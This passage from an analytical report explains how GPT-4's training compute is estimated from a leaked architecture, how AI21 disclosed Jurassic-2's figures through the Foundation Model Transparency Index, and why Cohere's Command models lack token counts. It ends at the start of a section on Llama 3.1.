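In the last column, the developer has a much more efficient training method and reaches the same losses with a hundredth of the compute. The plot is consistent with either case, and equally with a developer that has a poor method and an enormous budget.

If OpenAI had stated the compute of any model on the plot in FLOP, a reader could divide it by that model's r to get C₄, but this is impossible because the smaller models are anonymous. Borrowing b from a published scaling law doesn't work either, because outsiders have neither OpenAI's test text nor its training method. The HumanEval formula doesn't reveal C₄ because, although a reader can recover k, α absorbs C₄.

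### The leak of July 2023

Four months after GPT-4's release, Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023) in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI. They wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", but they named none. They dismissed safety as the reason for OpenAI's secrecy and argued that the company kept the design private because "what they've built is replicable". They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon.

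SemiAnalysis sold the article to subscribers, but anyone can read the opening, which puts GPT-4 at more than 1 trillion parameters and says OpenAI aimed for a hundredfold increase in scale over GPT-3. The detailed figures spread through copies on Twitter and Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* summarised the model's size and data, and *GPT-4 Tokens* reproduces the passage on chips and cost. Most outsiders who use the numbers are therefore relying on copies of a paid article with anonymous sources.

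| Quantity | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion, in 120 layers |
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each; two work on any one token |
| Parameters shared by all tokens | about 55 billion |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion |
| Training tokens, counting repeats | about 13 trillion |
| Chips | about 25,000 Nvidia A100s |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days |
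| Utilisation | about 32 to 36 percent |
| Training compute | about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cost at $1 per chip-hour | about $63 million |

According to the leak, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 16 alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks two of them for each token. The leaked parameter figures are consistent with one another. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters each plus 55 billion shared parameters make 1.83 trillion in total, and two experts plus the shared parameters make the 277 billion used for each token.

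Two of the leaked numbers contain errors. Copies of the leak list about 560 trillion FLOP for generating one token, but at two FLOP per active parameter it should be 560 billion. The $63 million cost is also slightly too high for the stated duration, since 25,000 chips at $1 an hour cost $60 million over 100 days and would need 105 days to reach $63 million. Neither error affects the compute estimates, but nobody edited the leaked numbers as a developer would edit a technical paper.

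### Estimate from parameters and tokens

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The calculation uses only the active parameters, as Epoch AI recommends for mixture-of-experts models in *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times too high.

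According to the leak, the 13 trillion tokens include repeats, because OpenAI passed over the text data twice and the code four times. The number of distinct tokens must then be between 3.25 trillion (if all the data were code) and 6.5 trillion (if all of it were text).

On these figures, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, mostly because it was trained on more data. The number of active parameters grew by a factor of 1.6, from 175 billion to 280 billion, while the number of tokens grew by a factor of 43. GPT-4 would have had about 46 tokens per active parameter, compared with GPT-3's 1.7, which is plausible for a model trained after the Chinchilla results. Patel and Wong also argue in their opening that it makes sense to train well past the Chinchilla optimum when many people will use the model.

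### Estimate from chips and days

An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Taking the middle of each leaked range, 95 days (8.2 million seconds) and a utilisation of 34 percent, gives

25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 8.2 million × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At the low ends of both ranges the answer is 1.9 × 10²⁵, and at the high ends it is 2.4 × 10²⁵.

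The two methods agree almost exactly, probably because whoever compiled the leaked figures calculated the utilisation from the parameters and tokens instead of obtaining it separately. Running 25,000 A100s at full speed would produce 6.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and 6.74 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. Dividing the first estimate, 2.18 × 10²⁵ before rounding, by those totals gives 36 percent and 32 percent, the same range as in the leak. If the utilisation was calculated this way, the second method only reverses the division and doesn't independently confirm the first.

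GPT-4's compute can also be estimated from the chip count, the duration and the utilisation of other training runs. Epoch AI's documentation gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical utilisation for large runs, which implies 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 25,000 A100s over 95 days. Meta's reported speed for its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, on the same type of chip, works out at about 48 percent of the peak, which would put GPT-4 at about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leak attributes part of GPT-4's lower utilisation to repeated failures, after which OpenAI had to restart from saved copies of the model.

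Even without the leaked utilisation figure, the two methods agree to within about 50 percent. But the figures for parameters, tokens, chips and days all come from one article, so if its sources were wrong or guessing, both estimates are unreliable.

### Evidence from outside the leak

A few facts depend little or not at all on the leak. Lowe told Kahn about six months of work after pretraining, which means pretraining ended around September 2022. A run of 90 to 100 days would have started around June 2022, when the A100 was Nvidia's main chip for such work. The leaked hardware and dates fit that timetable.

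*GPT 4.5* quotes a discussion in which an OpenAI employee says "we kind of used the convention" of a hundredfold increase in compute for each major version number. That would put GPT-4 at about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³. This is the closest OpenAI has come to confirming the scale, but the figure is rough because the speaker was describing a convention, not a measurement. If the hundredfold increase referred to effective compute, which also counts better training methods, the number of operations would be smaller.

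Inflection, another developer, said that it used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute to train Inflection-2.5. Forty percent of Epoch AI's own GPT-4 estimate would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 1.0 × 10²⁵ that Inflection had reported for an earlier and weaker model. Epoch AI therefore assumes at least 1.0 × 10²⁵ for Inflection-2.5. Dividing that by 0.4 puts GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ or more. This is also weak evidence, because Inflection may have taken its GPT-4 figure from the leak.

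Patel and Wong also argue from speed, and readers can check this argument without trusting their sources. To generate a token, a chip must load every active parameter from memory. People read at up to about 1,000 words a minute, so a chatbot needs to generate about 33 tokens a second to keep ahead of them. A server running a model with 1 trillion active parameters would have to read 33 trillion parameters from memory every second to serve one user. They calculate that even a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not keep up, and put the practical limit for such a server at about 300 billion parameters. GPT-4 reached human reading speed on the older A100s, so they conclude that it cannot use all its parameters at once. The argument supports a figure near 280 billion only if a single server handles each user's requests, since a developer could spread a larger model over several.

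| Basis of the estimate | GPT-4's training compute | Does it rest on the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Chips, days and the leaked utilisation | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, and probably on the same calculation |
| Chips, days and a typical utilisation | 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, for chips and days |
| Hundredfold increase over GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No, but may mean effective compute |
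| Inflection's 40 percent comparison | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more | Possibly |

### Epoch AI's figure and its uncertainty

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the duration of training. According to its documentation, the group prefers to count operations from a model's design and data when enough information is available, because hardware estimates usually require a guess at utilisation.

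Epoch AI grades the reliability of its GPT-4 estimate differently in two places. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP marks the estimate "Low-precision". Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of the weakest grade, "Speculative", because the estimate depends on second-hand reporting about the chips and the training duration. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for that grade extends a factor of 31 in each direction. For GPT-4, that is about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is slightly more than the compute used to train DeepMind's Gopher, and the high end is about 2,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

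That interval is too wide at the top. At the leaked utilisation, 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 95 days would have required about 750,000 A100s. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI analyst Josh You that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025, more than two years after GPT-4's pretraining. The bottom of the interval is harder to exclude, because the algebra of the scaled plot shows that a sufficiently efficient method could reach GPT-4's loss with much less compute. Given the leak, the hundredfold convention and the limits on OpenAI's chips, a range of about 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is reasonable. The documentation's grades are broad categories for a whole database, and Epoch AI gives each model the grade of its most uncertain entry among compute, parameters and data.

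The leaked inputs are now standard. Transformer attributes the 25,000 chips and the 90 to 100 days to "leaked data". Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, an analysis for Epoch AI, refers to the 90 to 100 days "it took to train the original GPT-4" in a sentence that does not mention that the duration comes from unnamed sources. Lee calculates that a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do about 70 GPT-4-scale runs in that time.

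OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by Pachocki, has since supplied one of the missing measurements, a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's codebase. The essay gives no compute figure for the model, although OpenAI's *GPT-4 contributions* lists Pachocki as overall lead for pretraining. The loss fixes the height of the scaled curve at r = 1, where L = a + m, but it doesn't determine C₄.

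## Jurassic-2: a model sold without a published size or training run

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells access to language models, announced Jurassic-2 in a press release on 9 March 2023. It published no size, token count or compute figure for the model, though it had published most of these figures for its previous one. AI21's launch post does not mention the omission, whereas OpenAI listed the details it was withholding when it released GPT-4 five days later.

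### The white paper on Jurassic-1

In 2021 AI21 released two Jurassic-1 models, J1-Jumbo with 178 billion parameters and J1-Large with 7.5 billion. The white paper, *Jurassic-1* by Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, compares them with GPT-3 models of similar size and gives their layer count, layer width and vocabulary size. J1-Jumbo has 76 layers where GPT-3 has 96, because a then-recent theory put the best depth for a model of that size at about 80 layers. AI21 trained the models on 300 billion tokens of publicly available text, partly imitating the mix OpenAI had reported for GPT-3. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* lists Wikipedia, news publications and StackExchange among the sources.

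The white paper has no compute total, but the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives

6 × 178 billion × 300 billion = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

which is almost the same as GPT-3. An estimate from the machines isn't possible, because Lieber and colleagues mention only "over 800 GPUs over many months" and not the type of chip.

AI21 gave Jurassic-1 a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, five times the size of GPT-3's, and included whole phrases such as "bank accounts". Its tokenizer produced 0.163 tokens per byte of English text, against 0.227 for GPT-3's. Jurassic-1's 300 billion training tokens would therefore cover about 39 percent more English text than GPT-3's 300 billion, for about the same compute.

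Lieber and colleagues also measured loss per byte on 19 bodies of text, for their own models and for the GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold. J1-Jumbo averaged 0.488 nats (0.70 bits) per byte, and OpenAI's Davinci averaged 0.564 nats (0.81 bits). Their Davinci result on computer code, 0.447 nats per byte, converts to the 0.645 bits per byte that Rae and colleagues later listed for GPT-3. Despite J1-Jumbo's lower loss, the two models tied on the benchmark tasks, with an average of 66.7 percent. AI21, like EleutherAI, had to infer from test scores which GPT-3 sizes OpenAI was selling.

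### What AI21 published for Jurassic-2

AI21's launch post, *Announcing Jurassic-2 and Task-Specific APIs* (2023), named three model sizes, Large, Grande and Jumbo, but did not give their parameter counts. AI21 credited the improvement over Jurassic-1 to "cutting-edge pre-training methods" and more recent data, running to mid-2022. It also said that the new models supported six languages besides English and responded up to 30 percent faster than Jurassic-1.

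The main evidence of quality was a result on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a set of benchmarks from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. AI21 ran HELM's public code itself and reported that Jumbo ranked second, with a win rate of 86.8 percent. The product listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, gives the same win rate for Jurassic-2 Ultra, which is probably Jumbo under a later name. According to the listing, the training text included computer programs and the model can handle 8,192 tokens at a time.

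In its launch post, AI21 Labs wrote that Grande ranked above models up to 30 times larger, which hints at Grande's size. The largest conventional language models with published sizes then had 530 to 540 billion parameters. If AI21 had one of those in mind, Grande had about 18 billion. No comparable clue was available for Jumbo, the model that most research would have used.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

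CRFM also runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index with researchers from several other universities. The index scores developers on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models on which others build products. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), assessed ten developers, each on its flagship model, against 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 32 cover the resources that go into a model ("upstream" indicators), 33 cover the model itself and 35 cover its distribution and use.

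Seven upstream indicators concern compute:

- the amount of compute
- the duration of training
- the number and type of chips
- the owner of the chips
- the energy used
- the carbon emitted
- wider environmental effects

Ten more indicators cover data, including its size and sources, how the developer selected and filtered it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Model size is a separate indicator in the group on the model itself, and no indicator covers loss.

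A developer earns a point by disclosing the fact in question, and one significant figure is precise enough for a number such as compute. The 2023 edition used only information that developers had made public by 15 September. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 85 percent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Developers had two weeks to contest their scores.

| | GPT-4 | Command (Cohere) | Jurassic-2 |
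|---|---|---|---|
| Total, out of 100 | 48 | mid-30s | 25 |
| Upstream, out of 32 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Data, out of 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compute, out of 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model size, out of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fortune (2023) reported GPT-4's total score on the index and the range that included Command's. GPT-4 ranked third of the ten models, although OpenAI had refused to describe its training, because the index also gives points for usage policies, safety tests and similar documents. The total is therefore a poor guide to what a developer discloses about compute. GPT-4 and Command each received only one compute point, because their developers named the owner of the chips. Command received no points for model size, although Cohere has published sizes for Command models.

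Other developers did little better on these questions. None of the ten earned the point for compute, and according to Stanford CRFM (2023) only two disclosed their model's size. Bommasani and colleagues were surprised that no developer gave a sufficiently precise FLOP total, since several had published enough to estimate one.

### AI21's figures of May 2024

For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) changed the method by asking developers to report on all 100 indicators. The reports could include facts the developers had never made public. Of the 19 developers approached, 14 submitted reports and Cohere declined. The average score rose from 37 to 58, and the share of compute points earned rose from 17 to 51 percent. OpenAI gained one point overall and none on compute. AI21 gained 50 points overall, the largest rise the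 paper mentions, and earned six of the seven compute points and six of the ten data points.

CRFM published AI21's answers as *AI21 Labs* (2024), which disclosed the size, compute and hardware of Jurassic-2 for the first time, fourteen months after the model's launch.

| | Jurassic-1 (2021 white paper) | Jurassic-2 (2023 launch post) | Jurassic-2 (May 2024 report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 178 billion | Not given | 60 billion |
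| Training tokens | 300 billion | Not given | "A corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens" |
| Data sources | Public text, partly modelled on GPT-3's mix | Not given | Common Crawl (filtered), Wikipedia, BookCorpus, arXiv and StackExchange |
| Compute | Not given; the rule gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Not given | 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chips | More than 800, type not given | Not given | 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google TPU v4s |
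| Training time | "Many months" | Not given | 8 weeks |
| Energy | Not given | Not given | 570 to 760 megawatt-hours |
| Loss | Per byte, on 19 bodies of text | Not given | Not asked |

AI21 presumably meant the largest of the three models, which would leave the sizes of Large and Grande unpublished. On these figures, Jurassic-2 had a third as many parameters as Jurassic-1 and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. Before the report came out, an outsider who assumed that the new Jumbo was as large as the old one and followed the same ratio would have estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times AI21's figure.

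The disclosed numbers do not quite fit together. The rule gives

6 × 60 billion × 1.2 trillion = 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP

and AI21's total is 39 percent higher. One explanation is that 1.2 trillion is the size of the text collection and AI21 went through it about 1.4 times. The total may also include later training stages or the smaller models. CRFM's instructions ask developers to make clear whether a compute figure covers a single run, but AI21 gave only the number and still earned the point.

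The hardware figures fit AI21's total less well. A TPU v4 peaks at about 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a little below an A100, so all the chips could have performed 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in eight weeks. AI21's total would then imply a utilisation of 15 percent, half the low end of the range Epoch AI considers typical. Some of the chips probably worked on Jurassic-2 for only part of the time. An estimate from the hardware at typical utilisation would have been 1.2 to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two to three times AI21's total. Even a correct chip count and duration can give a wrong estimate if the developer moved chips between jobs.

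Some of the other answers contradict each other. AI21 stated that no third parties took part in developing the model, but also that outside organisations helped to filter and augment the data. Elsewhere it stated that it had not augmented the data. It still earned the points, because each indicator measures only whether the developer has disclosed an answer. The carbon figure is written as "2-300" tonnes, which Bommasani and colleagues interpret as 200 to 300. The size and token count are probably correct, since they are simple facts and their ratio is plausible, but the compute total is best read as accurate to within a factor of about two.

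### The December 2025 edition

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, and the average fell to 40 from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall came from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote most of the indicators, often making them stricter, and kept only nine unchanged. Six of the companies did not submit reports, so the team relied on public information for them. Cohere again declined to take part.

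On average, companies earned 26 percent of the points on compute and 15 percent on data properties, a group of five indicators covering the size and make-up of the training data and outside access to it. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used for their final training run. OpenAI and Anthropic earned no compute points. Neither named its compute provider, which nine of the companies did.

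AI21 disclosed compute, energy and carbon emissions for Jurassic-2 in 2024, but disclosed none of them for its newer model, Jamba 1.6, in 2025. Stricter scoring cannot explain this change. AI21 still came third overall in 2025, with 66 points. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported in April that Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a separate yearly survey of the field, still relied on the 2025 results.

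### What the missing figures do to research

HELM tests a model by sending it prompts and scoring the answers, so it can rank a model whose developer has published nothing about it. For fourteen months, researchers could look up how well Jurassic-2 performed on standard tests but not how large it was or how much compute its training had used. Researchers who plot benchmark scores against compute must either leave out a model like this one or estimate the missing value, as Epoch AI does for its database.

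*Astronomia ex machina* left GPT-4 out of its comparison of training runs, so the largest run it covered was PaLM's, at about a ninth of the usual compute estimate for GPT-4. Anyone who took the comparison as representative of the field in 2023 would have badly underestimated the largest runs.

Excluding models without published compute can distort a study of scores and compute, because the developers who withhold it are not a random selection. Random exclusions would reduce the study's precision without biasing its average result. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose least about the models thought to use the most compute, judging by Epoch AI's estimates. Developers who release their model's parameters also disclose more. In the 2023 index, they earned 53 percent of the upstream points, and the others earned 9 percent. A collection of models with published compute will therefore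 contain too many open-weight models and too few of the largest.

Losing the largest models does not by itself bias the estimated effect of compute, provided the same relationship holds at every scale. It does force researchers to extrapolate. The result becomes misleading when secretive developers also have better training methods, as in this invented example:

| Model | Compute in FLOP | Benchmark score | Compute published? |
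|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²³ | 40 | Yes |
| B | 10²⁴ | 50 | Yes |
| C | 10²⁵ | 60 | Yes |
| D | 10²⁴ | 60 | No |
| E | 10²⁵ | 70 | No |
| F | 10²⁶ | 80 | No |

A researcher who has only models A, B and C finds that ten times the compute adds 10 points, and predicts a score of 70 at 10²⁶ FLOP. Model F actually scores 80. Fitting a line to all six models gives 12.7 points for each tenfold increase, which overstates the effect of compute because part of the gain came from better methods. The true effect for a fixed method is 10 points, so the smaller sample gives the right estimate of that effect but underestimates the performance of the leading models. A policymaker who wants to know what a given amount of compute can now produce needs the excluded models. A researcher studying compute alone may do well enough without them, as long as the remaining developers use similar methods.

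Jurassic-2 shows that an excluded model need not be very large. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's Gopher, and if AI21's own HELM result is right, it outscored nearly every other model on the benchmark. Leaving it out would make that amount of compute look less productive than it was. AI21's figures are imprecise, but they would have been good enough to include it. Estimates from its disclosures range from 4.3 × 10²³ to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That roughly fourfold range is wide for a single model but small compared with the seventyfold gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

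## Cohere's Command models: size published, training run not

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Since 2024 it has published the sizes of its main Command models and released their parameters for download, but not the number of tokens it trained them on. Calculating training compute requires both the size and the token count. Tiny Aya, a small model from 2026, is the exception.

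### Early models and Command R

Cohere first sold its models under names that described their size. *Extremely Large (Beta) Release*, dated March 2022, calls the model the company's "biggest and most performant" and gives a limit of 1,024 tokens of text, but no parameter count. In November 2022, *Current Model Upgrades + New Command Beta Model* announced better medium and extra-large models and the first Command model.

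HELM, the Stanford benchmark set, lists Cohere's small, medium, large and extra-large models of 2022 at 410 million, 6.1 billion, 13.1 billion and 52.4 billion parameters, and two Command beta models at 6.1 billion and 52.4 billion. The matching sizes suggest that Cohere built the Command models by training its medium and extra-large models further. HELM sometimes lists figures that the developer has not made public, such as 7.5 billion parameters for Jurassic-2 Large, which AI21 left out of its launch post. Oracle, a business partner of Cohere, supports the larger Command figure in *Cohere Command 52 B*, a page for customers who run the model on Oracle's cloud service.

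HELM lists the same parameter count for the June and November 2022 versions of the extra-large model, although Cohere reported that the later version did better on most tasks. The gain must have come from more training tokens, better data or a better method, none of which can be inferred from a parameter count.

In March and April 2024, Cohere released the parameters of Command R and Command R+ for non-commercial use. *llm-command-r*, by the software developer Willison, gives their sizes as 35 billion and 104 billion parameters. Cohere also gives 104 billion for Command R+, and its August 2024 update of the model, trained on 23 languages, is the same size.

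Neither release came with an account of the training data. OSAI Index's *Command-R*, from a Dutch-supported catalogue of AI models' openness, found only a name, "coheretext-filtered", and a size of 200 gigabytes. In *Please document pretraining datasets*, Hugging Face user markding asked Cohere for more detail and suspected that its data statement described models several years old. The dataset's size supports that suspicion. At the 0.227 tokens per byte of GPT-3's tokenizer, 200 gigabytes is about 45 billion tokens. Training a 35-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take 700 billion tokens, or about 15 passes through the collection.

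### Command A and the models of 2026

Cohere's technical report on its next large model, *Command A* (2025), gives the size as 111 billion parameters and describes the network design in detail. It lists the kinds of training data (web text and code, synthetic data, human-written examples and text from specialist vendors) without amounts or shares. Cohere trained the model on Nvidia H100 chips, but the account of pretraining omits the number of chips, the length of the run, the token count and the compute. The report mentions loss only to note that sudden jumps in it seldom forced Cohere to intervene.

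Some of the figures in Cohere's account are precise but of little use to an outsider. In the last phase of pretraining, Cohere lowered the size of the parameter updates over 50,000 steps while feeding the model better data and longer documents. The account doesn't give the number of tokens per step. At 1 million, the phase would have covered 50 billion tokens, and at 10 million, 500 billion.

Cohere's research arm disclosed more about Tiny Aya, a model for 70 languages. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, report 3.35 billion parameters, 6 trillion training tokens and 256 H100 chips. The usual rule gives

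6 × 3.35 billion × 6 trillion = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 30 to 50 percent utilisation the run would have taken 11 to 18 days. It may have been shorter, because the team did some of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. The total also excludes an "extensive" set of test runs of 200 billion tokens each. Thirty such runs on a model of the same size would have used as much compute as the final run.

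Command A+, released in May 2026, is Cohere's first mixture-of-experts model. Cohere's documentation lists 218 billion total parameters and 25 billion active ones, and describes the training data only by type. Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026), a form that European law requires, names one dataset, Common Crawl, and offers three ranges for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. For a model with 25 billion active parameters, the middle range alone corresponds to 1.5 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of such forms by the research group AIAL, gives Cohere's a C for both transparency and usefulness.

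| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Data sources | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command beta (2022) | 6.1 and 52.4 billion, listed by HELM | Not given | A name and 200 gigabytes, probably for models of this period | Not given | Not given |
| Command R and R+ (2024) | 35 and 104 billion | Not given | Not documented | Not given | Not given |
| Command A (2025) | 111 billion | Not given | Types only | Chip type only | Not given |
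| Tiny Aya (March 2026) | 3.35 billion | 6 trillion | Types and languages | 256 H100s; the rule gives 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Anyone can measure it on the base model |
| Command A+ (May 2026) | 218 billion, 25 billion active | A broad range | Types, and Common Crawl by name | Not given | Not given |

### Compute from 104 billion parameters

To estimate the compute for Command R+, an outsider has to supply a token count. One common guess is the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, which gives 2.08 trillion tokens:

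6 × 104 billion × 2.08 trillion = 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Another is to assume that Cohere used about as much text as other developers did that year. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which would give

6 × 104 billion × 15 trillion = 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The higher compute estimate is about seven times the lower one, and the difference comes entirely from the token count. Anyone can confirm the model's size by counting the parameters in the downloaded files.

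The geometric midpoint of this range is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within a factor of 2.7 of either end. Epoch AI rates an estimate in its database "Confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of three. The Command R+ estimate would meet that standard only if Cohere's true token count lay between the two guesses, and nothing Cohere has published guarantees this.

Other models of the time make the upper end less likely. The day after Command R+ was released, Rahman, Owen and You published *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), which found that Falcon-180B had the most training compute of any downloadable model, at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the upper end, Command R+ would have used two and a half times as much. However, their comparison covers only models with enough published detail for an estimate, and they listed another 86 that might have exceeded 10²³ FLOP.

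The two guesses are further apart for smaller models. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, the token count is 20 × N and the rule becomes C = 120 × N², so halving the size cuts compute to a quarter, whereas with a fixed token count it only halves compute.

| Model | Parameters | FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter | FLOP at 15 trillion tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 111 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 7 |
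| Command R+ | 104 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| Command R | 35 billion | 1.5 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 21 |
| Tiny Aya | 3.35 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 3.0 × 10²³ | 224 |

Among these models, the estimates can be checked only for Tiny Aya. Its actual compute of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP is 90 times the estimate based on 20 tokens per parameter and 40 percent of the estimate based on 15 trillion tokens. For Command A, the choice of estimate also affects which rules might apply, because the higher one is almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which European rules add further duties.

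The 20-to-1 ratio is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, because it could refer to active or total parameters. For Command A+, it gives 500 billion tokens and 7.5 × 10²² FLOP if applied to active parameters, or 4.4 trillion tokens and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP if applied to total parameters.

### Why 20 tokens per parameter is a poor guess

The ratio doesn't account for the cost of running a model, which is why Meta trained its smaller LLaMA models well past it. A company that sells models to businesses has the same reason to do so. Processing each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with half as many active parameters costs about half as much to run.

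The scaling law as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it shows what a developer gives up in return. It predicts a loss of 1.953 for a 104-billion-parameter model trained on 2.08 trillion tokens. A 52-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss with about 5.5 trillion tokens, which is 105 tokens per parameter. The training compute for the two models would be

- 104 billion parameters: 1.30 × 10²⁴ FLOP
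- 52 billion parameters: 1.70 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The smaller model takes 31 percent more compute to train but uses about 10¹¹ fewer FLOP for each token it processes after training. After about 4 trillion tokens, the saving equals the extra training compute. In practice this point probably comes sooner, because chips generating text spend much of their time loading parameters from memory, and a smaller model has fewer to load.

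Cohere plainly cares about the cost of running its models. According to *Command A*, the model runs on two A100 or H100 chips. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) describes efficiency as "a core constraint" and says the newer model needs at least two H100s or one next-generation chip. If Cohere had the same priority when it developed Command R+, it probably trained that model on well over 2.08 trillion tokens.

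Tiny Aya is an extreme case, with about 1,800 training tokens per parameter. Applying that ratio to Command R+ would be as misleading as applying Chinchilla's, because it implies 187 trillion tokens, far more than any developer is likely to have used in 2024. Larger models usually get fewer tokens per parameter because developers have a limited supply of good text. Salamanca and colleagues also used a training schedule that let them choose the number of tokens during the run, so a developer doesn't need to fix the ratio in advance.

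### What the released parameters add

When a model's parameters are downloadable, outsiders can check its size and design, run their own tests on it, and measure its loss on held-out text.

The result is the loss of the model Cohere released, which differs from the loss of the base model. The OSAI Index found no version of Command R from before the later training stages. According to Cohere, Command A also went through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and preference training after pretraining.

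Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's predictions in ways that have little to do with how well it learned to predict ordinary text. In supervised fine-tuning, Cohere counted the loss only on the answers, not the prompts, so this stage did not train the model to predict what users write. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that passed tests or that people preferred, whether or not they resembled typical text. A model trained to answer in a particular style gives less probability to other continuations, including many found in books and web pages, so its loss on those texts usually rises. Its loss may fall on text that resembles a helpful answer.

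For Command A, Cohere trained six specialist versions on subjects such as code, mathematics and safety, and averaged their parameters into one model. It then trained six more from that model with reinforcement learning, averaged those too, and finished with further rounds of training on human preferences. In some of the supervised stages, Cohere mixed in a little pretraining data or penalised the model for moving too far from its pretrained parameters. Either would have limited that movement, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

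If later training changes a model's loss even slightly, an estimate of compute based on that loss can be far off. Under the refitted scaling law, a 104-billion-parameter base model would have a loss of 1.953 after 2.08 trillion tokens and 1.920 after 15 trillion, a difference of only 0.033 nats for a sevenfold increase in compute. If Cohere had used 15 trillion tokens and later training had raised the loss by 0.033, an outsider who assumed the measured loss was the base model's would conclude that Cohere had used about 2 trillion. The law's constants were fitted to different text with a different tokenizer, so this calculation shows only how sensitive the estimate is to small changes in loss.

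Comparing one Command model with another has the same weakness, because a difference in measured loss could come from pretraining or from the later stages. Command A+ also has a new tokenizer, which Cohere reports is 20 percent more efficient on Arabic. If that means a fifth fewer tokens for the same text, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a 25 percent higher loss per token.

Cohere released both Tiny Aya Base and Tiny Aya Global, the version that went through later training. They share a tokenizer and a network design, so anyone can run the same text through both and measure how much the later training changed the loss. The result would not carry over to Command A, because Salamanca and colleagues deliberately kept Global's preference training light. The last part of Base's pretraining also included data written as instructions and answers, so Base was not trained only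 on ordinary text.

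## Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek: compute published, and loss anyone can measure

Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek publish the number of training tokens, which Cohere leaves out. Anyone can also download their base models and the versions that went through later training. Outsiders can therefore calculate the models' training compute and measure their loss, though neither company releases its training data.

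### Llama 3.1 405B

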